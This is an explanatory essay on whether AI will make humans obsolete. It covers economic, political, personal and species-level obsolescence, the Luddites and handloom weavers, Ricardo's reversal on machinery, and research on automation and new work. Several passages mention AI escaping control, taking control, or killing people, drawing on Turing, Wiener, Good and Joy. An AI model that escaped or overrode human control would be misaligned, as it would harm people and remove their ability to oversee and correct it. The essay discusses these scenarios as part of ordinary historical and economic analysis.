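# Will AI make humans obsolete? The worry, and the charge that it is an objection to all technological progress

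## What does it mean to say that AI will make humans obsolete?

Humans would be obsolete if they were no longer useful or used for the things they now do. Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that takes intelligence when a person does it. Some people fear that AI will make humans obsolete, first in paid work, then in running society, and perhaps eventually altogether. Others reply that people have had the same fear about every important machine, and that it amounts to an objection to technological progress. Many add that the world is varied enough to have room for both humans and machines.

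As of October 2026, the leading AI systems can write and test software, solve many research-level mathematics problems, and finish some computer tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or more. They still make serious errors, and people still set the goals and check much of the work.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher defines obsolescence as "being no longer useful or used" and adds that it does not mean death or nonexistence. He thinks that human obsolescence is imminent and that people should welcome it at work. But he uses the word for more than one thing. Early in the book he writes that humans will no longer control the fate of the planet, while in an interview with the Futures Podcast he agreed that he was talking about the workplace. Those are very different predictions, and much of the quarrel over AI comes from people using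 one word for both.

### Four senses of the word

In the economic sense, people are obsolete when nobody will pay them enough for their labour to live on. Losing one trade is not enough. By Danaher's figures, about 40 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, but the people who left the land found other ways to earn a living. The horse is a better example. A World Economic Forum article (2015) puts "peak horse" in the United States in the 1910s. Horses were as strong and fast afterwards as before, but an additional horse was no longer worth its feed and care. People could become obsolete in this sense and still be quite secure. Suppose that machines do all the paid work, every citizen owns a share of them, voters decide how to run them, and people spend their days on children, sport and politics. People would then be completely obsolete in the economic sense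 but not at all in the other three.

In the political sense, humans become obsolete when institutions no longer depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives people some power over their governments. If a state drew its revenue from mines run by machines and used machines to keep order, its rulers would lose nothing by ignoring their subjects. This could happen even if those subjects still farmed and traded with one another, earned a decent living and found the work worthwhile.

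Obsolescence as a species means that humanity loses its place, either because it goes extinct or because AI systems succeed it as the leading or only intelligent beings. Extinction stretches Danaher's definition, but the popular fear includes it. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Bill Joy, 2000) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans with the marsupials of South America. When the isthmus of Panama joined North and South America, slightly more efficient mammals from the north wiped out nearly all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec expected robot industries in a wholly free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Extinction could also happen without such competition, if a machine escaped control and killed people who still had jobs, votes and plenty to do.

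In the last, personal sense, a person is obsolete when nothing they do seems to need doing. Danaher takes this harm seriously. In his summary of the book, he warns that automation outside work can block human achievement and turn people into "moral patients", who passively receive well-being without bringing anything about through their own actions. A doctor whose signature the law requires on every diagnosis can be obsolete in this sense even though she is well paid, votes, and belongs to a species in no danger, because she knows the machine had the right answer before she opened the file.

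The four can cause one another. People who earn nothing may soon have little political influence, and much of the worry is that one loss will lead to the next. That link needs its own evidence. Falling wages do not by themselves show that a government has stopped needing its citizens, and strong demand for plumbers is no evidence that humanity will keep control of its machines.

### Tasks, automation and general intelligence

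A task is a single piece of work, such as milking a cow or checking an invoice, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, but rarely all of a job's tasks at once. In Danaher's account of farming, machines took over tilling, planting and most harvesting, while people still picked fruit because heavy machinery bruises the crop. Engineers then built gentler robots, and breeders produced shorter, wider apple trees that a robot could pick more easily. A task that is hard to automate today may become easier to automate because the machine improves or because people rearrange the work around it.

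Economists call a machine a substitute for a worker if it replaces the worker's contribution, and a complement if it makes that contribution worth more. The same harvester can be a substitute for the labourers who used to cut the wheat and a complement to the farmer who drives it, since an hour of the farmer's time now brings in far more grain.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people do. Full automation is the state in which machines can do every economically valuable task, including physical ones, whether or not they are used for all of them. Machines might not be used for every task they can do because AI systems need compute (computing resources, chiefly chips and time on them), which costs money and is limited at any moment. A system that could do a given task may be used for something more profitable instead.

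### The idea from Butler to Joy

The fear of being replaced by machines is older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Butler argued that people were building their own successors as masters of the earth, which is obsolescence in the species sense, in the form of succession. He expected humans to survive and live under machines as horses and dogs live under humans. They would probably be better off tame than wild, since the machines would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. The letter nonetheless ends with a call to destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this, as the same letter imagines a "fertile union between two steam engines". But read literally, it is the only text in this history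 that exactly fits the charge of objecting to all technological progress.

Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the foundation of computer science, distinguished two of the senses, doubting economic obsolescence but expecting something much closer to succession. In the closing paragraph of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) predicted that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. But he also wrote that the machines would before long outstrip "our feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control at some stage.

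In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk that its catalogue entry dates to 15 May 1951, Turing added that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He also explained why he put digital computers in a class of their own. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program and enough storage and speed, it can imitate any other calculating machine. It will not replace a bulldozer, but if the brain is a machine whose behaviour calculation could in principle predict, a computer could imitate a brain too. Turing granted that critics could reasonably challenge these assumptions, and that nobody yet knew how to write the program.

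Nine years later the concern had shifted to control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) reported that a checkers program could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He worried that a machine may finish its task before anyone understands how it is doing it, so human criticism, though always possible in theory, comes too late. In his example, a bottle factory is instructed to maximise production, and its owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. This is closest to the political sense of obsolescence, in which people remain in charge in name but the process continues without their input. Wiener rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better, but he did not want anyone to destroy the machines.

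The statistician I. J. Good made a still larger prediction and drew the opposite conclusion from it. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. History of Information, a reference site, credits Good with originating the idea that others later named the technological singularity. Good was describing the obsolescence of the whole species as thinkers and inventors, and he was in favour of it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent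 Machine* begins with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide readership in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He feared that he was helping to create "the technology that may replace our species", so he too meant the species sense, with extinction as the outcome. The passage that first alarmed him touches on all four senses. In it, machines do all the work. Either people come to rely on the machines' decisions until they can no longer switch them off, or a small elite keeps control and no longer needs the masses. The elite may let the masses die out, or may keep them alive, fed and entertained, with lives so purposeless that they need treatment. Joy learned only after reading the passage that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known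 as the Unabomber. He wrote that Kaczynski was "clearly a Luddite", but that saying so did not dismiss the argument.

Joy wrote "I am not a Luddite" and credited the Industrial Revolution with immeasurable improvements in everyone's life. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote a reply to his essay, conceded that he was "no luddite". He proposed giving up only those technologies that are too dangerous, and his model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons.

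### The Luddite Award

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, and their name is now the usual label for opponents of technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used to give an annual Luddite Award for the year's worst obstruction of innovation. Its ten nominees in December 2015 included "alarmists" about AI, campaigners against autonomous weapons, and the American states that had banned red-light cameras. ITIF (2015) described all such people as neo-Luddites who want "a world that is largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". In a press release the same day, ITIF named the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk; IBTimes UK also listed Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, among the nominees. The "alarmists" won with 27 percent of the public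 vote.

Silicon UK reported that Hawking, Musk and Gates had warned about AI's threat to the human species. Hawking had told the BBC that a thinking machine could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and supersede humans, Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat", and Gates had agreed with Musk. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, gave an economic reply, that a country that wants higher productivity, more jobs and higher wages should speed up AI. That may be true, but it doesn't address Hawking's point.

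Atkinson also had a better argument, which was that talk of doom, whatever the speaker intends, frightens the public and policymakers into withdrawing support from research that would do a great deal of good. This is a claim about effects, and one could test it. It is different from the claim that fear of AI is at bottom a dislike of progress, which Atkinson conceded was false of Musk and Hawking, the two most famous people on his list. When ITIF (2016) announced the result, it quoted him as saying, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He also noted that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research.

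### Three arguments

Each side has a stronger case than the slogans suggest. In the versions below, italics mark the premise that each argument depends on most and that a sensible opponent would attack first. The worry is as follows.

1. AI systems will become able to do nearly everything that people now do, at least as well and more cheaply.
2. *Employers, governments and private persons will then use the machines, and will need people for too little to matter.*
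3. People's income, influence and sense of purpose rest largely on other people's need for what they do.
4. Therefore people stand to lose their income, their influence and their sense of purpose.

The first premise is a forecast about technology. Someone may accept it and still reject the second, because people may keep doing tasks that AI can do. How much harm follows depends on the third. The argument as stated covers the economic, political and personal senses of obsolescence. The fear for the species doesn't depend on the second and third premises, since machines beyond human control could displace people whom others still needed.

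The progress charge is an argument about consistency.

1. Every labour-saving technology makes some people obsolete at something they used to do.
2. *Whatever is objectionable about obsolescence through AI was already present in those earlier technologies, so that AI differs from them only in degree.*
3. Therefore anyone who objects to AI because it makes people obsolete must object to all technological progress.
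4. Technological progress has made people far better off, and an objection to all of it is a mistake.
5. Therefore the objection to AI is a mistake as well.

The history of farming supports the first premise and much of the fourth. Danaher notes that countries have generally grown richer as the share of their people who farm has fallen. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, and Turing's universal machine is one reason to doubt it. A harvester displaces people from one kind of work, but a machine that could imitate the brain might also displace them from the work they move to next.

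The coexistence argument says less about the worriers and more about the world.

1. The world holds an enormous variety of work, needs and resources, and human wants have no fixed limit.
2. Machines, however capable, run on limited compute, energy and materials, and cannot do everything at once.
3. *What they leave undone will be valuable enough for people to live on and to keep a place in society.*
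4. Therefore the world has room for both.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but they do not establish the third. The article on horses makes this point with a parody, remarking that a century ago one could have said with equal confidence that scarcity would persist and that most horses would "still have useful tasks to perform". Horses could indeed still do some work, but it was worth less than the cost of feeding them. Unlike horses, people own property, vote, and buy things from one another. These differences may save them, but a defender of the coexistence argument has to show that they are enough.

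## What did earlier opponents of machines object to, and what happened?

The Luddite movement began near Nottingham in March 1811 among framework knitters, who already worked with machines. They made stockings on a type of frame that William Lee had invented in the reign of Elizabeth I. The queen refused Lee a patent because she thought his frame might cause unemployment, and James I refused him for the same reason. Two centuries later the frame supported a skilled trade, whose recognised body, the Company of Framework Knitters, negotiated with employers.

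The knitters targeted the "wide" frames, on which some employers made cheap and inferior lace goods, and employers who evaded the customs of the trade. They did not want to abolish the frame itself. Their letters often appealed to the authority of the Company. The raids were violent. According to a reward poster from early 1812, which appears in Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, masked men with pistols, hammers and clubs entered the house of George Ball, a framework knitter at Lenton, struck him and broke five stocking frames.

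In Yorkshire the machine breakers were croppers, highly skilled men who finished woollen cloth by trimming its nap. Gig mills and shearing frames could do that work, so the croppers faced mass unemployment. Enoch Taylor of Marsden built the shearing frames, and the croppers called the hammer they used to break them "Enoch".

In the north-west, cotton weavers attacked steam-powered looms. They had no trade body like the knitters', and their letters included petitions to the government for higher minimum wages and an end to child labour. They left spinning machines alone, although Lancashire crowds had attacked those in 1768 and 1779. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, by the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), cites an older history of the trade to explain why. The growing cotton trade soon rehired the workers displaced by spinning machines, many of them as weavers.

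Parliament did not give the weavers what they asked for. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Large strikes were impractical because workshops were scattered around the country. Workers instead put pressure on employers by breaking machines, which the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot". The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. In 1812 Parliament made machine breaking a capital crime, despite Lord Byron's protests. At York in January 1813, prosecutors charged more than 60 men, some of whom had nothing to do with the movement. Thirty went free, and the courts sentenced others to death or to transportation overseas. Scattered raids continued until 1816.

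The historian Malcolm Thomis thought that the Luddites' attacks implied no "necessary hostility to machinery as such", since a machine was an exposed target in a dispute with its owner. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) goes further, arguing that the Luddites did not fear machines at all, only their social effects and who controlled them. That fits the knitters well but the croppers less so, because a shearing frame would have done the croppers' job whoever owned it, and they plainly wanted it gone. Still, they were objecting to one particular machine, and nothing in the record shows any Luddite group opposing machinery in general. By Transformer's account, active Luddites also never numbered more than the low thousands, at a time when textiles employed as many as a million people.

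### Spinners and weavers

Cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century gave people good reason to think that machines were harmless to workers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Weavers still worked by hand, so the growing supply of cheap yarn meant more of them were needed. Weaving was easy to learn, needed little money to start and could be done at home, and thousands of people took it up, including many former spinners. In this golden age, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver supposedly worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings.

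Handloom weavers' pay then fell. In the wage series Acemoglu and Johnson use, average weekly pay dropped from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Adjusted for prices, it more than halved between 1806 and 1820, when it was about a quarter of its level in the golden age. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's weekly earnings would buy. The average of the four fell from 281 pounds in the years around 1800 to 103 pounds in 1818–1825.

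These figures are rough. Employers paid weavers by the piece, so earnings varied a good deal between weavers, and those petitioning Parliament had a motive to exaggerate. But witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same collapse.

It is harder to say how much of the early fall was due to the power loom. In 1820 Britain had about 14,000 power looms and 240,000 handloom weavers, or roughly 17 weavers to each loom, and piece rates for muslin at Bolton had been dropping since 1800, when there were hardly any power looms. The number of weavers also kept growing, from 184,000 in 1806, because the trade was easy to enter, and this overcrowding must have caused part of the fall. There is much less doubt about the power loom's effect after 1820. By the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1833 there were at least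 100,000 power looms.

Handloom weavers had few other jobs to go to. Factory weaving employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, many factories preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control, and no other industry in Lancashire was booming. Pride also kept weavers at home, where they decided when to start and stop and worked among their families. The historian E. P. Thompson wrote that a man who entered the mill fell in status to "a servant or a 'hand'". Tens of thousands stayed at their looms on starvation wages even though factories by then paid better. There were still at least 200,000 handloom weavers in the early 1830s.

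### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, probably formed his view of machinery during the good years. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he retracted this in a new chapter, "On Machinery", in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

His old argument was close to the coexistence argument. Suppose a new machine means a stocking maker needs fewer workers. The owner still has the capital that used to pay them and will want to use it, so he will employ them to make something else. There will always be something else to make because, as Adam Smith had said, the desire for comforts and ornaments, unlike the desire for food, seems to have no limit. Workers therefore keep their wages and enjoy cheaper stockings.

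Ricardo now thought that this mixed up two things. Employers live on profit, which is what remains of the year's output after they have replaced what it cost to produce. (He called this the net produce.) Workers depend on the whole output, or gross produce, because their wages come out of it. A machine can keep profits up while total output falls, and he gave an example:

1. A capitalist has £20,000. Of this, £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessaries, which he uses to pay wages. Each year his workers produce £15,000 worth of goods. That replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 in profit, which he consumes.
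2. One year he has half his workers build a machine. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 but only £7,500 worth of goods, because only half the workers were producing them.
3. He takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods. His capital is still worth £20,000, but only £5,500 of it is left to pay wages.
4. From then on, his smaller workforce needs to produce only £7,500 a year with the machine's help. That replaces the wages and gives him the same £2,000 profit as before.

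In Ricardo's example, the capitalist has lost nothing, but the fund for wages has dropped from £13,000 to £5,500 and many of his workers have no job. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

He did not call for stopping the machines. The example assumes that the machine arrives suddenly, but he thought that in practice inventions came in gradually and mostly absorbed new savings. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more out of the same profit, and those savings would in time employ people again. If the machine raised output enough, every class would gain. A country that discouraged machinery would also drive its capital abroad, where it would employ none of the country's own workers, while a machine kept in England at least needed men to build and work it.

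That last reassurance fails if machines can build and run one another, and Ricardo seems to have seen this. In a letter of June 1821, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour now does, "there would be no demand for labor". Some forty years before Butler, Ricardo had described how full automation would make humans economically obsolete.

It is not certain what changed Ricardo's mind. The economist John Barton had put a similar argument to him in 1817, and he had rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson think events persuaded him. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819, served on its committee on the Poor Laws, and heard a great deal about weavers who could not live on their wages. That August, troops broke up a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, and the weavers' anger was plainly part of the protest. This explanation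 is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The only reason Ricardo himself gives is his mistake about net and gross produce.

### Engels' pause

The weavers' experience does not show how machinery affected workers as a whole, because one trade can suffer while workers in general do well. The economic historian Robert Allen compared output per worker across Britain with real wages, which are adjusted for the cost of living. In Allen (2009), *Engels’ pause*, he named the early decades of stagnant pay after Friedrich Engels, who had described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

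| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

In Allen's explanation, the new technology made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved part of their profits and invested them in more machines and buildings. Once the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology required, wages rose along with output. Stagnant pay thus helped to finance the growth that later raised wages. But by Allen's figures real wages did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830, so the gains came too late for anyone whose working life fell in those years.

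Crafts (2020) disputes Allen's figures in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. He recalculated the rise in output per worker up to 1840 as 39 percent, and pointed out that wages grew by 18 percent when adjusted with Allen's own cost-of-living index. More importantly, he rejected Allen's estimate that labour's share of national income fell from about 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860, and estimated that it rose to 60 percent.

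They differ because workers value a wage by what it will buy, while employers compare it with the price of what the worker makes. Manufactured goods such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper faster than the things workers bought, so wages could keep up with the value of output and still buy little more than before. Profits did rise as a share of income, but on Crafts's figures the increase came out of landowners' rents. He also noted that the population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770. Under the conditions of earlier centuries, growth at that rate would have cut wages by about a quarter by 1820, so even a small rise was an achievement.

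Crafts has the better data on output, and his argument makes Engels' pause a weak precedent for the idea that machines shift income from workers to owners across a whole economy. But his figures still show a pause, with output per worker growing 1.6 times as much as the buying power of wages between 1770 and 1840. His argument also doesn't change the case of the handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed on any measure.

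### Predictions that work would run out

The Luddites feared for their trades. The more famous warnings of the twentieth century were about labour as a whole, and they came from people who did not oppose technology.

The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) during the Depression to cheer his readers up. It popularised the phrase "technological unemployment", meaning unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes called this "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought that within his and his readers' lifetimes, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they had been taking. He expected that within a hundred years people in the richer countries would live four to eight times as well, and that the struggle for subsistence would be over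 or nearly so, provided there were no important wars and no great growth in population. People would still want some work to keep them contented, so he suggested sharing what was left in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

He worried about obsolescence in a personal sense. If people had evolved to solve the economic problem, solving it would deprive them of their traditional purpose, and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown to follow. He pointed to the idle rich, most of whom he thought had failed disastrously at living with nothing they needed to do.

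The hundred years end in 2030. Keynes was right about living standards but wrong about working hours. Income per head in Britain and the United States is already more than four times its 1930 level. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and most of the productivity gains since then have gone to the well-off. People turned out to want more goods, or at least more income, rather than the extra time Keynes expected them to want.

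The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of 35 that included the chemist Linus Pauling, sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. The revolution that concerned them most was "cybernation", the use of computers and self-regulating machines in production. As Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed* summarises the argument, Americans assumed that anyone who wanted a job could find one and live decently on the pay, but jobs were disappearing as machines became cheaper and more efficient. In time, systems of machines would produce potentially unlimited output with little help from people. The committee thought this change had already begun. It proposed an adequate income for everyone as a right, whether or not they worked.

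Unemployment then fell as the Vietnam War expanded, and public interest in the subject faded. A major federal study found that automation was displacing workers in the short run but not causing lasting unemployment. In the 1930s, too, the alarm had followed a rise in unemployment and ended with a war. So the committee had probably mistaken a weak labour market for the beginning of the end of work. The memorandum's description of the machines was also decades early, because computers in 1964 could not do most of what factory workers and clerks did.

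In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that human labour would stop being the most important factor of production, just as tractors had replaced farm horses. He gave no date, so it is hard to say whether he was wrong or early. Unemployment stayed fairly high in most advanced economies for the rest of the century, but the number of Americans in work has grown by more than half since he wrote, as new kinds of jobs appeared.

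### Monks, radio and margarine

Some opposition to new things fits the charge of objecting to all progress much better. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe on the island of Murano, appealed to the Doge of Venice against the printing press. He complained that printers were selling indecent books so cheaply that anyone could have them, and that even young girls were learning sinfulness from Ovid. He also had a financial interest, since his monastery earned money from handwritten manuscripts. The Doge ignored him. Transformer recounts that articles in the popular press in the 1930s warned that radio would keep children indoors and leave a generation physically weak and mentally undeveloped, though many of those children went on to fight in the Second World War.

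The Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma collected cases like these in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), including coffee and margarine. Margarine was a cheap substitute for butter, and American dairy farmers, who stood to lose customers, got Congress to tax it in 1886. In such cases, people claimed that a product would corrupt or injure its users, but it was mostly harmless, and the complaint came from distaste for novelty or from a rival seller. These are real precedents for those who think fear of AI is the same sort of thing.

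The handloom weavers said that they were becoming poor, and they were right. A man who took up the trade at twenty in 1800 was sixty before British wages as a whole were keeping pace with output, and his own trade never recovered. His skill was obsolete in the economic sense for the rest of his life, but human labour in general was not. Even while the weavers' pay collapsed, employment grew across much of the British economy and there was no mass unemployment. From the 1830s the railways, and later heavy industry, created new kinds of work, mostly for people younger than he was.

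## Do past false alarms show that this one is false?

Keynes, the Triple Revolution committee and Leontief all expected machines to take over most of people's work, but so far people have always found other work. Many conclude that the fear of AI will prove just as unfounded. The strength of that inference depends on why the earlier forecasts failed and whether the same cause will persist. The inference also applies mainly to economic obsolescence.

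### Why work did not run out

A popular explanation is that the forecasters committed the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does leaves less for people. The economist David Schloss named it in the 1890s, when he criticised workers who held back their output to leave work for their friends. On this account, the forecasters forgot that when a machine makes a product cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, which somebody also has to produce.

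People who worry about machines do often assume that there is only so much work to do, but not all of the famous forecasters made this mistake. The committee of 1964 expected potentially unlimited output, with machines doing nearly all of the work, so it can hardly have thought that the amount of work was fixed.

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives a more useful account, separating three effects of new technology on the demand for labour. Suppose a company buys software to check its invoices.

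- The displacement effect is that clerks lose the task of checking invoices, which lowers the demand for their labour.
- The productivity effect is that the company's costs fall. It can cut its prices, sell more and hire more people for whatever the software cannot do, and its customers have money left over to spend elsewhere.
- The new-task effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement, is that work appears which nobody did before and which people do better than machines. The company might employ someone to investigate frauds that the clerks never had time to look for.

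The productivity effect can be small. If the software costs only slightly less than the clerks it replaces, the clerks lose their jobs and hardly anyone else has more to spend. Automation can then lower real wages even though it raises total output.

New tasks proved Keynes and Leontief wrong, according to *The race between machines and humans* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016). Railways, steamboats and cranes replaced stagecoaches, sailing boats and dockers, but they also needed engineers, machinists, repairers, conductors and a new class of managers. The same seems to have happened more recently. American employment grew by 17.5 percent between 1980 and 2007, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about half of this to the extra growth of occupations with new job titles.

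*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) sets out a leading theory of why work did not run out, which explains how automation and new tasks might keep pace with each other. When automation reduces the demand for workers, their pay falls. Lower pay makes it less profitable to automate the next task and more profitable to invent something that employs people, so inventors shift their efforts and the demand for labour recovers. But this works only if inventing new uses for people remains about as easy as before, compared with inventing ways to replace them. If automation has become permanently easier, the economy settles into a state that is worse for workers. The theory also allows for work to run out, because in the full version of the model machines end up doing every task if capital becomes cheap enough relative to wages.

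The balance between displacement and new tasks began to shift before the current generation of AI. In a 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because automation displaced workers faster, fewer new tasks appeared, and productivity grew more slowly.

### New work since 1940

Economists long had no good measure of how much new work had appeared. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) built one in *New Frontiers* from the index of job titles that clerks at the United States Census Bureau use to classify people's answers.

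People describe their jobs on the census form in their own words. When clerks repeatedly find a title that matches nothing in the index of occupations, they report it, and managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Each edition of the index lists about 35,000 titles. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 and kept only the added titles that seemed to describe new work. They left out "software applications developer", for example, because "software developer" was already listed.

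The index adds new occupations some time after they appear. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as inventor of aeroplanes in 1910, but the index added "airplane designer" only in 1950. It added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. Many other additions, such as "tattooer" in 1950 and "sommelier" in 2010, probably reflect rising incomes and changing tastes more than technology.

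Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of Americans working in 2018 were in jobs with titles added to the index since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers.

This is a rough figure, because the Census Bureau does not count how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if 30 percent of the titles in an occupation were new, 30 percent of its workers held them. When they tested this method on complete census records for 1940, occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more of their workers in new titles, but not proportionally more, so 60 percent may be somewhat too high. A new title also does not always mean a new activity, since a solar electrician is still an electrician. But even if the true figure were 40 percent, new work would have been a very large part of why people stayed employed.

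Autor and colleagues then looked for the source of the new work by comparing the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed. A patent for an automatic mail processor, for instance, matched the work of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation, meaning it could make the product better or more varied, if it resembled what an occupation produced. A patent for strengthening fingernails matched the occupation that includes nail technicians.

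New job titles tended to appear in occupations with many augmentation patents. Automation patents did not predict new titles, and occupations exposed to them lost employment. To check the direction of causation, Autor and colleagues used technical breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and found the same pattern.

This is a problem for the view that automation itself creates the jobs that replace the ones it destroys. New work came from other inventions and growing demand during the same decades, so there is less reason to expect new jobs to follow automatically in future. Since 1980, the job losses linked to automation seem to have grown while the gains linked to augmentation have not, although Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too imprecise to settle this. For people without a college education, much of the new work since 1980 has been in low-paid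 personal and health services.

### If machines can learn the new tasks

People displaced by earlier machines could move to new tasks that only people could do until somebody designed a machine for those as well. With AI, there may be no need to design another machine, because a single system can learn many kinds of task.

The economist Daniel Susskind agrees that technology increases the amount of work, but he denies that people will necessarily do it. He calls the assumption that they will the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". HRM, a magazine about human resources, quotes his example of satnav, which now makes some people better drivers. Once software drives the car, satnav will make the software more efficient instead, and no increase in demand for journeys will bring the drivers back. In *A World Without Work*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Susskind (2026) said that the effect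 of technology on demand for human work depends on how much it substitutes for people and how much it complements them.

In *A World Without Work*, Daniel Susskind pointed out that machines can now work out how to perform a task themselves. He expected them to advance "gradually, but relentlessly" into the work that people do. Open Letters Review's *A World Without Work by Daniel Susskind* acknowledges that machines can already do most of the tasks that economists once confidently considered safe, but objects that he assumes a great deal to reach his conclusion. The objection has some force, because passing several supposed limits does not prove that there are none. But new tasks will stop protecting human workers if machines can learn most of them, even if not all, about as quickly as people can.

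How quickly machines learn new work therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a new kind of work adds to the total amount to be done, and people need two years to train for it. If machines take twenty years to learn it, a newly trained person can expect eighteen years of employment, and inventors have plenty of time to come up with something else. If machines take three years, that falls to one year, and few people will bother to train. If machines can do the work on the day it appears, it never becomes a human job.

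People might still find work in the last case because computing power is scarce and the machines are in use elsewhere. But their grandparents stayed employed for a different reason.

The usual reply is that people have said "this time is different" about every technological revolution. *The future will not belong exclusively to either humans or machines* (The National, 2026) argues that each one looked unprecedented and, in an important sense, was. Farming's share of American jobs fell to almost nothing, yet the country employs many times more people than it did two centuries ago. The article acknowledges that AI differs in speed and scale, but predicts that judgment, creativity, trust, leadership and empathy will become more valuable as machines take over routine mental work.

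The history of farming cannot support that last prediction. Farm workers could move into factories and offices because tractors were no use there. To find out whether AI will be of no use for judgment or creativity, one has to look at what AI systems do.

The reply works well against someone who says only that AI is unprecedented, but less well against someone who names a difference that other people can check. The Triple Revolution committee named one in 1964, when it said that machines would soon need little help from people. That was false of the computers of the day, but AI systems in 2026 are much closer to fitting the description. The companies that make them are poor judges of how close. Their leaders say that within a decade they will build a system that outperforms people at every cognitive task, but Susskind (2025) notes in *Automation Anxiety* that they have a strong financial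 interest in talking up what their systems can do.

### What a list of false alarms can prove

People sometimes base the argument from history on a single example. In a social media thread that drew attention in 2024, the argument was that AI will be safe because coffee, which people once feared, turned out to be safe.

Critics of this argument point out that it proves almost nothing, because everyone already knew that people sometimes worry needlessly. Even coffee is a doubtful example of needless worry, because kings disliked coffee houses for fear that people would plot revolution there, and some people did. People have also worried too little, as they did about tobacco and leaded petrol, but a list of those cases would not show that AI is dangerous. Those who fear AI sometimes make the same mistake when they recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful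 energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is very little evidence about AI.

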